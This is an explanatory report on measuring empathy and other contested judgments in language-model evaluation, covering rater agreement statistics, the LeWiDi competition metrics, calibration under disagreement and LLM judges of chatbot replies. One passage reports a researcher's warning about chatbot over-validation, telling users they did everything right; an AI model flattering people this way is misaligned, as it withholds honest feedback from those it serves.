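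Across the 21 questions, the LLM tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is." Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since nobody can closely match a noisy median. But a model did badly on the question about dismissing emotions, where experts agreed moderately well, and Gemini's 0.59 on interpretations was higher than a fourth expert would probably achieve. Gemini's score may be that high partly because the median usually follows the two experts who agreed.

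### Why the crowd scored lower

The crowdworkers' median kappa with the experts was 0.33. The preprint also gives 0.20 in its discussion, but its table of kappas supports 0.33. Crowdworkers agreed with the experts more than the LLM did on only three questions: emotional reactions, relevance and fluency.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation. They suggest that people without training give the writer credit for good intentions, while experts judge what the message says. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. Experts considered this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three cited the reply as an example of validating emotions, encouraging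 elaboration and demonstrating understanding.

In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the response. The experts never contradicted one another in this way, but some conversations had many more crowdworkers than experts, so a crowdworker was more likely to disagree by chance.

Generosity lowers kappa even if two groups rank the replies identically. With squared distances, weighted kappa is

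2 × covariance / (variance of one + variance of the other + squared difference in averages)

Suppose the experts' and the crowd's ratings both have a standard deviation of one point, and the crowd rates every reply exactly two points higher than the experts do. Kappa is then 2 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.33, even though subtracting two points from each of the crowd's ratings would make them match the experts' perfectly. The real crowd's kappa is also 0.33, but the example of the dismissive reply shows that some of the gap comes from real differences of opinion. How much of it a correction for generosity would close can't be determined from kappa alone.

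Kumar and colleagues reject two other explanations, that the crowd was too small and that it was too poorly trained. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level, and neither did the hour of training that EPITOME's raters received.

The evidence on training is mixed. EPITOME had only one rater per reply, so it should have the noisiest crowd ratings of the four datasets. Yet its trained raters' agreement with the experts averaged 0.53, compared with 0.23 for Perceived Empathy and 0.29 for Lend an Ear. They did much worse than the experts on explorations (0.51 against 0.76), but on emotional reactions their 0.70 was higher than both the LLM's 0.64 and the roughly 0.6 that a fourth expert would probably reach. EPITOME also has shorter texts and a simpler scale, so training may not be the reason for the higher agreement, but these figures don't show that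 training fails.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the crowd rates as it does because people may fail to recognise more empathic messages, since most write only moderately empathic ones when asked to comfort someone. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment by several of the same researchers, found that people often feel empathy without expressing it, but reliably identify replies that follow the experts' principles as more expressive of empathy. This counts against the earlier explanation, and the crowd may share more of the experts' standards than its kappas suggest, differing mainly in how it uses the scale.

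### What the recipients felt

In Perceived Empathy, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. Their ratings are available for six of the nine questions, which cover feeling understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. On these questions, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients at a median kappa of 0.33, while experts agreed with the recipients at 0.11.

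Raters had to judge, for example, how far a reply would make the recipient feel understood, and only the recipient knows that. Measured against the recipients' own ratings, crowdworkers were more accurate than experts, who did barely better than chance.

Kumar and colleagues are cautious about this result. Recipients mostly chose 5, 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, possibly to be polite about a stranger's effort, and the crowdworkers may have been generous for similar reasons. If so, the two groups' ratings would be similar even if they didn't agree on which replies were empathic.

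Crowdworkers must have had some idea of which replies recipients preferred, so politeness cannot be the whole explanation. If both groups had given high ratings but had no common view of which replies were better, the covariance in the formula would be zero, and so would kappa.

It is less certain that the crowd knew more than the experts. Suppose both groups' ratings correlate with the recipients' at 0.33, and all the ratings have a standard deviation of one point. If the crowd's average is the same as the recipients', its kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is two points lower, their kappa is 2 × 0.33 / (1 + 1 + 4), or 0.11. The published gap could therefore arise even if the experts ranked the replies as well as the crowd did. Correlations between the groups' ratings would answer this question, because differences in the average don't affect a correlation.

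Each reply has only one recipient, so researchers can't average out errors in recipients' ratings by adding more raters, as they can with experts or crowdworkers. These errors lower the highest achievable score.

There is also a case for not treating recipients' ratings as decisive. Groh warns in the Northwestern press release about over-validation, in which a chatbot avoids hard truths by telling people that they did everything right. A recipient of such a reply may feel very well understood, while an expert may think it did them no good. A service that trains counsellors has good reasons to score replies by the experts' principles, but a company that says its chatbot makes people feel heard should test that claim on the chatbot's users.

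A model that agrees well with one group of raters may agree poorly with another. On the same six questions, Gemini's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.63, but its agreement with the crowd was only 0.06 to 0.13. Since the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, Gemini's ratings may also have been a poor guide to how recipients felt.

### Coding what a reply does

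Three other studies from 2026 measured empathy in ways that might produce more agreement. One approach is to record what a reply does instead of asking how empathic it is. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, defined ten tactics, including paraphrasing, validation, advice, self-disclosure and offers of help. Three raters marked the phrases in which each tactic appeared and met regularly to refine the definitions. They then coded 787 sentences from 100 replies, half of them written by people and half by GPT-4 Turbo. Their average alpha was 0.78.

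That is considerably higher than the median alpha of 0.55 for the experts in Kumar and colleagues' study. Both the task and the preparation differed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap. The raters had also helped to write the definitions, and new raters using the same codebook might agree less. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that even among these three, turning one rater's ordered list of the tactics in a reply into another's took 3.7 changes on average, for lists of about 10.6 tactics.

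Coding replies into clear categories also leaves out information. The researchers dropped expressions of gratitude, terms of endearment and religious phrases such as "Praying for you" because they were rare. Coders can also agree on every tactic in a reply without judging whether the reply was comforting.

Gueorguieva and colleagues asked 500 other people to rate 593 replies for empathy from 1 to 5. Replies from the three LLMs averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and human replies averaged 3.71. Each reply's score is uncertain because only a few people rated it, but much of that noise cancels out in an average over hundreds of replies. Disagreement between raters therefore interferes much less with comparing two groups of writers than with checking a model's score for a single reply.

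### Training students to rate therapists

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) applied EPITOME's questions to transcripts of real therapy. The raters were students with some background in psychology, who attended workshops with definitions, practice and discussion. For each question, three of them rated 50 statements by therapists. Reliability was 0.63 for emotional reactions, 0.76 for interpretations and 0.83 for explorations.

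These look better than the experts' kappas, but they measure the reliability of three raters' average. Working backwards with the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one rater:

| EPITOME question | Average of three students | One student | Pairs of experts in Kumar and colleagues, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
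| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

On this basis, the students agreed less than the experts on two questions and more on interpretations. The comparison is rough because therapy transcripts differ from forum replies. Agreement was highest on explorations in both studies, which supports the view that people agree most about visible behavior. But the students agreed more about whether a therapist had communicated understanding than about whether the therapist had expressed warmth or concern, so the experts' difficulty with interpretations is not inherent in the question.

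Chen and colleagues point out that measures for clinical decisions conventionally need a reliability above 0.75. The average of three students' ratings reached that level for interpretations and explorations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ratings of emotional reactions would need to be averaged over about six students to reach it.

### Choosing between two replies

If raters differ mainly in how generously they score, asking them which of two replies is more empathic should produce more agreement than asking for scores. A strict rater might give two replies a 2 and a 3, and a lenient rater might give them a 4 and a 5. Their scores for each reply differ by two points, but both raters would choose the second as more empathic.

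*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study in which people applied very different standards to the same text, but generally rated an empathetic reply higher than a neutral or cold reply to the same question. The researchers therefore built a test from pairs of replies. They took the median of three to five ratings for each reply and treated the reply with the higher median as more empathic.

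The claim is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues don't report how often people agreed on the order. No participant rated both replies in a pair, so differences in how generously people score don't cancel out. If the lenient rater in the example gives the worse reply a 4 and the strict rater gives the better reply a 3, the worse reply ranks higher even though both raters would have preferred the better one.

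Automatic judges matched the human order more often when the replies differed more. When one reply was empathetic and the other was short and neutral, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the one with the higher human median 99.7% of the time. When the replies had similar length and practical content and differed mainly in tone, its agreement fell to 59.7%, and the best of the other automatic judges reached 60.7%. The researchers counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers these figures. Some of the remaining error must come from the judges and some from the human order, which rests on a few ratings by different people. Having the same people compare both replies would show how much of the error a better judge could remove.

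## A shared task that scores models against the spread of answers

Most of the evaluations described so far turned the raters' answers into one label, average or ranking before scoring a model. Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions that score models on how well they predict the disagreement itself. The organisers publish labelled data, teams build systems with it, and the organisers score the systems on texts whose labels they have held back. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third competition, which had submissions from 15 teams and used four datasets:

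| Dataset | What raters judged | Possible answers | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| MultiPICo | Whether a reply is ironic | Yes or no | 18,778 | About 5 |
| Par | How close two questions are in meaning | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Whether a statement follows from a context | Entailment, neutral, contradiction, or several of these | 500 | 4 |

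The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus (CSC) contains replies to imagined situations, while MultiPICo contains exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages. Par and VariErr NLI do not cover social judgments, but their raters disagree too. The four Par raters scored the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" at −1, −3, 5 and 4.

Teams could enter two tasks. In Task A, a system predicts the label distribution for each item. In Task B, it predicts each named rater's answer.

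### Measuring how far a prediction misses

For irony and inference, the organisers scored Task A by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If raters split 60–40 and a system predicts 90–10, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. The maximum is 2. VariErr NLI raters could choose several labels, so the organisers treated each label as a yes/no question and averaged the three distances.

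Manhattan distance ignores the order of the points on a rating scale. In one CSC item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Two raters scored its sarcasm at 1, one at 2 and one at 3. Suppose two systems predict these ratings correctly, except that one predicts a 4 instead of the 3 and the other predicts a 6. Each misplaces a quarter of the ratings, so each has a Manhattan distance of 0.5. Wasserstein distance multiplies the misplaced share by how far it has to move along the scale, which gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the first system and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. The organisers used Wasserstein distance for CSC and Par. Its maximum is 5 for CSC and 10 for Par because the scales differ in length, so scores on the two datasets aren't comparable.

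The previous competition, which Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, used cross-entropy as its main measure. The organisers dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it had several counterintuitive properties. Cross-entropy can mislead because it gives a perfect prediction of a 60–40 split a penalty of 0.67 nats, but an 80–20 prediction for a unanimous item a penalty of only 0.22. One confident miss can also outweigh many good predictions. If a system gives a probability of 0.1% to a label that one rater in five chose, that vote alone adds 1.38 nats to the item's penalty.

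Cross-entropy also makes scores hard to compare between datasets. In 2023, the best score was 0.185 on a set of abusive conversations and 0.472 on a set of offensive tweets. The raters were unanimous on 86% of the conversations but only 42% of the tweets. Nearly 30% of the tweets had a 3–2 vote and nearly 30% a 4–1 vote, so even a system that predicted every split exactly would score about 0.34 nats. That is roughly 70% of the winning score, assuming the organisers also used nats. With Manhattan or Wasserstein distance, such a system would score zero on any dataset.

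The measures for Task B are simpler. For irony and inference, the error rate is the share of raters' answers that the system gets wrong. For the rating scales, the organisers divided each error by the range of the scale, so predicting a 3 when the rater gave a 5 counts as an error of 0.4 on CSC's six-point scale and 0.2 on Par's scale from −5 to 5.

### What the teams achieved

The organisers provided a baseline that ignores the text. In Task A, it predicts the average distribution from the training data for every item, and in Task B it predicts each rater's most common answer (Ruiz, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*). The table compares this baseline with four of the systems. Lower scores are better.

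| Dataset and task | Baseline | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | BoN Appetit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC, distribution | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 0.928 |
| MultiPICo, distribution | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.466 |
| Par, distribution | 3.231 | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 1.797 |
| VariErr NLI, distribution | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.356 |
| CSC, each rater | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.231 |
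| MultiPICo, each rater | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.414 |
| Par, each rater | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.228 |
| VariErr NLI, each rater | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.272 |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. It used a large language model trained on more than 40 other datasets with disagreement, then on each competition dataset, and its prompts included as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit. DeMeVa, in second place, gave GPT-4o ten earlier answers from each rater, without further training. The third-placed system, twinhter, used a much smaller model trained on pairs of texts and raters. It did best on the two small datasets, but its lead over DeMeVa and Opt-ICL in predicting the distributions in Par, which had only 50 test items, was not statistically significant.

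These three systems also used raters' written explanations of their answers in the two small datasets. An explanation can nearly reveal the label, so the scores don't show how well a system could predict these raters' answers from the items alone. Every rater in the test data also appears in the training data, so LeWiDi did not test systems on unfamiliar raters. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information hardly helps predict such raters' answers.

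Individual people's answers were hardest to predict for irony. Only Opt-ICL was significantly better than the baseline, and its error rate was less than three percentage points lower. BoN Appetit, which prompted the reasoning model Qwen3-32B without training it, had an error rate almost ten points higher than the baseline's, although it predicted the distribution of answers better than the baseline did.

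Ruiz and colleagues, who built BoN Appetit, tested whether more computation would help by asking the model for ten predictions per item. On the CSC training data, a single prediction had an average Wasserstein distance of 1.00, and averaging the ten reduced it to 0.91. The researchers also tried a method that works well in mathematics, in which the same model graded each step of its own reasoning and they kept the prediction with the best grades. The predictions chosen this way had an average distance of 1.01. Choosing the closest of the ten each time, which requires knowing the raters' answers, would have reduced the distance to 0.51.

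Part of the benefit of averaging is mathematically guaranteed, because the distance of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average distance of the individual predictions. The 0.51 is too optimistic as a target because, with only four to six raters per item, the closest of ten predictions sometimes happens to match an unusual set of votes, and no reasoning about the text could identify that prediction in advance.

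In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) report that models often predicted unanimity on items that looked straightforward but divided raters. In one example, a post recalled the days when half an anna could buy something and the rupee was made of silver, and more than half of the raters found the reply "How old are you?" ironic. They suggest that matching the full range of human views may be impossible.

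Some of the false unanimity may have a simpler explanation, which is that DeMeVa predicts one answer for each rater and then counts the answers. Suppose each of five raters has a 70% chance of answering "not ironic". The best guess for each is "not ironic", so the predicted distribution is 100% "not ironic", with an expected Manhattan distance of 0.60. Predicting 70% "not ironic" and 30% "ironic" would reduce that to 0.35. This fits DeMeVa's results on irony, where it tied for second place in predicting individual raters but tied for sixth in predicting distributions. The best current models are also much better than GPT-4o and may judge such replies better.

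### The floor under a distance score

A distance of zero requires knowing how these particular raters voted. A system that knows only the wider population's true shares will still miss, because a few votes rarely reproduce those shares exactly. If the true split is 60–40 and five people vote, the result is 3–2 in favor of the more popular answer 35% of the time. Otherwise the observed shares differ from 60–40, and the Manhattan distance of a perfect prediction averages 0.33. The table shows the expected distance for some other cases:

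| True split | Prediction | 5 raters | 20 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60–40 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 60–40 | 50–50 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 90–10 | 90–10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 90–10 | 100–0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Nobody knows MultiPICo's true splits, but a rough calculation suggests how much of the error on it no model could remove. Suppose five people rate each exchange, the true split is always 80–20 one way or the other, and about a third of all the answers are "ironic". The baseline's distance would then be about 0.49, close to its actual 0.518, so these assumptions are plausible. A model that predicted every true split exactly would still have an average distance of 0.26, which is 62% of Opt-ICL's 0.422.

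That floor applies to systems that are given only the text. A system that is also told which five people voted could score below it, but there is little sign that this information helped much on irony. PromotionGo, which used no information about raters, scored 0.428, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL.

With five raters, a system that predicts 50–50 for a 60–40 item scores only slightly worse than a perfect one. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) warns that a model can score well on contested items by predicting about 0.5 for every item. The study therefore also tests whether models rank contested items above clear ones and whether their probabilities match the votes on clear items, both of which a model that always predicts 0.5 fails to do.

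The last two rows of the table show a more serious problem. With five raters, a system that wrongly predicts unanimity on a 90–10 item beats one that predicts the split exactly. All five raters will give the same answer 59% of the time, so unanimity is the median result, and Manhattan distance rewards predicting the median rather than the mean. PromotionGo was trained to minimise this distance, which encourages such rounding. Collecting more items only makes the wrong ranking more certain. The accurate system scores better once there are at least seven raters per item.

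Squaring the differences avoids this reversal. On the same 90–10 item with five raters, the sum of squared differences averages 0.036 for the accurate prediction and 0.056 for the unanimous one. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports such a measure, the soft Brier score, alongside Manhattan distance. The expected score is still above zero even for an accurate prediction, but a system can't improve it by misstating the shares.

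### Using two halves of a panel

An evaluator can estimate the floor without knowing the true splits by randomly dividing each item's raters into two equal groups and comparing their answers. If ten people rate a 60–40 item, the two groups of five will differ by a Manhattan distance of 0.48 on average. This is higher than the floor because both groups are noisy, while the floor compares one noisy group with a perfect prediction. Dividing by √2 corrects for the second group's noise and gives 0.34, close to the true floor of 0.33 for five raters. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so dividing by √2 again gives the floor for all ten, 0.24.

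The same idea gives a ceiling on correlation with average ratings. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked. The researchers randomly split each image's raters in half 2,000 times, and the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel, which implies that a perfect model would correlate with the panel's average at about 0.72. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so raising the correlation ceiling to 0.90 would take about 27 ratings per image.

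### How many raters to recruit

With a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items, and more items are often better for comparing average quality. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many documents twice. An extra document adds both another opinion and information about how a system performs on different material.

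The best way to spend a rating budget changes when a test scores predictions against the spread of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated ratings to compare pairs of models. Spending the budget on more raters per item made real differences easier to detect with absolute error and Wasserstein distance, while more items worked better for a count of how often one model beat the other. With 1,000 items, absolute error required at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, far more than most tests have.

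Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that fewer ratings can be enough. For each dataset they tested, at least one measure gave reliable comparisons with 1,000 ratings or fewer in total, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The two results are compatible, because this figure is for the most favorable measure on each dataset, and telling similar models apart takes more ratings. A developer who chooses a different measure may need many more ratings.

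Both estimates can be too low if the same people rate many items, because one unusually strict rater then affects all of those items. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters' individual habits, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

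The number of raters needed also depends on what a model has to learn. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli trained models on answers from some of the 100 raters who labeled each item in ChaosNLI, a set of inference items. About ten raters per item were enough for most of the improvement in matching the distributions, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items were contested. Most LeWiDi items have about five raters.

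### Comparing measures and training methods

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, proposed soft accuracy, a measure that is easier to interpret. It adds up the overlap between the predicted and actual shares for each answer. For a 60–40 split and a 90–10 prediction, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1, so soft accuracy is 70%. Soft accuracy equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so it gives the same information on a different scale.

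A common alternative, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, gives the same prediction a score of 0.91 out of 1. Kurniawan and colleagues proved that this score is never lower than soft accuracy, and warned that it can make poor predictions look nearly perfect.

They also tested whether the measures matched expert opinion. Eighteen lawyers read descriptions of legal problems and chose between pairs of predictions of which areas of law applied, making about 1,250 judgments. The researchers used these choices to rank 13 training methods, then correlated the ranking scores with each measure. One measure, soft F1, extends soft accuracy to items with several labels. For models built on RoBERTa, the correlation was 0.80 for soft F1, 0.67 for the Jensen–Shannon measure and 0.79 for ordinary F1 against the majority label. For models built on Llama 3, the correlations were 0.34, 0.54 and 0.00 respectively,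 none of them statistically significant. The lawyers were asked which prediction was more accurate, not which better matched the spread of lawyers' opinions, so this is weak evidence for choosing between distribution measures.

The results on training are clearer. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 methods on six datasets, including collections labelled for hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny and moral sentiment. Two simple methods did best overall. One repeats each text once for every rater's answer, and the other trains the model on the proportion of raters who chose each label. Each substantially outperformed training on majority labels in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Most of the exceptions involved Llama 3, often when the researchers scored it against majority labels. Training directly on the evaluation measure rarely worked better than these two methods.

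### Calibration when people disagree

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) showed that this measure penalises models for correctly predicting human disagreement.

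Suppose a model predicts a 60–40 split for every item in a set, and raters split 60–40 on each. The model's top answer matches the majority label every time, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only 60%. Its calibration error is therefore 0.40, even though each prediction matches the raters' split exactly. To reduce that error, the model would have to predict more agreement than exists.

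Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on part of ChaosNLI. By the usual measure, an oracle that predicted the exact share of raters who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary RoBERTa model. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03.

They proposed instead measuring the distance between the predicted and actual shares for each item, using half the Manhattan distance. The oracle's distance is zero. RoBERTa's was 0.26, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.22. The scaling made both very bad and nearly perfect predictions rarer.

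As a benchmark, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and used them to predict the shares among all 100. Two such panels had almost identical patterns of error, while both versions of RoBERTa did far worse. A model could do better than a panel of 20, because the panel's own votes are noisy. On a 60–40 item, a model that predicted the true shares exactly would be about 0.04 from the shares among 100 raters. The limited number of votes can therefore explain very little of RoBERTa's error of 0.22, and a better model could remove most of it. With only five raters per item, the LeWiDi scores can't support nearly as firm a conclusion.

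### Turning a distribution into a decision

The main objection to scoring models against the distribution of answers is that a deployed system often has to make a single decision. Gordon and colleagues raised this objection about toxicity, and it applies equally to a chatbot that must either answer a request or refuse it.

A platform can make better decisions from the distribution of readers' answers, combined with a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is, than from a majority label. Suppose it considers showing people a comment they find offensive twice as bad as removing one they find acceptable. It should then remove any comment that more than a third of readers find offensive. It would remove a comment that 40% find offensive and keep one that 10% find offensive, although the majority label for both is "acceptable". Another platform could use the same predictions with a different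 threshold.

But a good distribution score doesn't guarantee good decisions. If 30% of readers find a comment offensive, predictions of 20% and 40% are both at a Manhattan distance of 0.2 from the actual split. If a platform removes comments that more than a third of readers find offensive, only the 40% prediction would lead it to remove this comment wrongly. Developers who know the threshold should also count wrong decisions and weight them by how much harm they do.

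In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give both a decision and a measure of disagreement. For sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, it outputs one label, an explanation, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that should match the share of raters who chose that label. If 60% of raters found a tweet offensive, the ideal output is "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6. Lu and colleagues report that the model stayed about as good at predicting the majority label, while its confidence matched the raters' disagreement better.

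Part of the training reward depends only on how close the implied shares are to the raters' shares. For that 60–40 tweet, "offensive" with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.7 out of 1 on this part, while "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.8. The wrong decision scores higher because its implied split of 40–60 is closer to the raters' split than 90–10 is. A separate reward for explaining the label can offset this, but Lu and colleagues give it less weight on contested items, where the wrong decision is most likely.

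## Chatbot replies scored by a model when people disagree

A sarcasm test gives a model a fixed list of answers to choose from, but a chatbot can reply to a message in countless ways, so someone has to grade its replies. Developers increasingly use an LLM judge for this, and check the judge by comparing its grades with people's on a sample of replies. Disagreement among those people can make a good judge look bad, and can lead developers to choose the wrong judge, which then misgrades the chatbots.

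### Five opinions on every turn

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of conversations written by professional scriptwriters about everyday tasks such as choosing a phone or fixing a printer. The researchers hid the next turn of a conversation and had language models write their own. Five people compared each model's turn with the scriptwriter's. They rated how closely the content matched (1 to 5) and how similar the style was (three levels), and judged whether the model's turn was a reasonable way to continue. UPHELD has 30,715 sets of these ratings.

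All five raters agreed on only about 25% of the data points, and the average kappa was 0.33. In one conversation, somebody couldn't decide which car to buy. The scriptwriter suggested test-driving a popular truck. The model's reply contained a long list of questions about passengers, fuel and budget, and one rater marked it as unreasonable. The instructions gave excessive wordiness as a valid reason for that rating, but another reader might welcome the questions.

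Subasic and colleagues first considered asking raters which of two replies was more reasonable. In a pilot study, raters struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, so the researchers used a yes-or-no question instead. Direct comparisons may therefore help when some raters score more generously than others, as they do on empathy, but not when most replies are good enough.

The next table shows how often an LLM judge gave the same score as the largest group of raters:

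| Agreement among the five raters | Raters who gave the winning score | Judge on a five-point scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
| Three or four agreed | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five agreed | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, even though the yes/no judge scores about twice as high as the five-point judge on contested turns. Random guessing would match 20% of the time with five equally common scores and 50% of the time with two. Near misses also count as errors for the five-point judge, though many would be matches on a two-way scale. When five people answer yes or no, at least three always agree, so the groups in the table, which include turns where only two agreed, must come from the longer scales.

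Correcting for guessing narrows the gap only slightly. Where three or four raters agreed, the five-point judge is 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, or (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.80, and the yes/no judge is 60% of the way, or (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50. Near misses on the five-point scale may explain much of the remaining gap. Unequal base rates may also matter, since a judge that usually gives the most common answer will often be right.

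The results show a sign of this. A second yes/no judge, which also had to explain its answers, matched the raters almost as often (0.72, 0.78 and 0.92). But according to the published prompts, it answered a different question, which was whether the reply seemed natural and human. Its correlation with the raters' content scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the judge asked about content.

### What the drop on contested turns means

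Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of how difficult a turn is. These turns may be harder for the judge, but a noisy answer key would produce the same pattern. Suppose the yes/no judge gives the answer most people would give 93% of the time, however much people disagree about the turn. If the majority answer among five raters differs from what most people would say on a fifth of the most contested turns, the judge will match the raters' majority on only about 76% of those turns (0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.2), almost the same as in the table.

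The judge's results on unanimous turns may also overstate its ability. To check the raters, the researchers included random replies and reworded versions of the scriptwriter's own turn, and the raters agreed most on these. A judge needs little skill to see that a random reply has different content. Even so, the five-point judge missed the exact score on 37% of unanimous turns, and disagreement among those five raters can't explain these misses.

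Another comparison shows more clearly that a better judge is possible. Across all turns, the LLM judges' scores had correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 with the raters' content scores. A simple measure of similarity in meaning, calculated from numerical representations of the texts, reached 0.58 with the same raters, so the ceiling must be above 0.40. The researchers used different types of correlation for yes/no and graded scores, which makes small differences unreliable, but the five-point judge, which also gave graded scores, reached only 0.26.

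Subasic and colleagues then combined the automatic measures in a model trained on the raters' scores, which reached a correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.23 and 0.32 on two other collections, so the model had partly learned the habits of these raters or the style of these conversations. A simpler combination generalized much better.

The instructions may also have affected which chatbot looked best. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the newer GPT-4o, and a follow-up on 60 turns found that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging. Raters had to give a content score of 3 or lower to any reply that included details missing from the scriptwriter's version. This rule may explain part of GPT-4o's lower score, and that part would remain even if every rater agreed.

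### More than one acceptable answer

Comparing a reply with a single scriptwriter's version assumes that there is one right thing to say. Subasic and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for practical tasks. They had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD turns and then judge whether the two had similar content. GPT-4o judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But this measures how consistent GPT-4o is with itself. Two people could still take the conversation in different directions, as the car example shows.

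Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, propose counting an answer as correct if it is right under any reasonable reading of the task. Their example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!", which raters must classify as derogatory or not. An American may think of a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise an old slur. Both answers are therefore acceptable, and an answer key that lists only one will mark some correct answers wrong.

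Collecting every acceptable answer is expensive, so Guerdan and colleagues calculate a range for the true score. As a simplified example that ignores rater mistakes, suppose a model matches the answer key on 70 of 100 yes/no items and an evaluator estimates that 20 items have two acceptable answers. Up to 20 of the model's 30 mismatches could be acceptable answers, so its true score is between 70% and 90%. If the evaluator also knows which items might have two answers, and only 12 of the mismatches are on those items, the range shrinks to 70–82%.

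Under this rule, human disagreement no longer adds to a model's error. On the earlier invented test, a model that got every clear comment right but sided with the minority on every 6–4 comment would score 100%, provided both answers were acceptable. But we then learn nothing about a model from contested items, because when there are only two options, either answer counts as right.

Evaluators also need a way to decide which answers are acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest treating items with low agreement as doubtful, but then a rater's mistake or prejudiced opinion can count as an acceptable answer. Khurana and colleagues want a model to identify the possible readings of an ambiguous text, but to represent people's different opinions about a clear one. They reviewed 64 papers and found that researchers have rarely studied this distinction.

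### Asking for one answer or all reasonable ones

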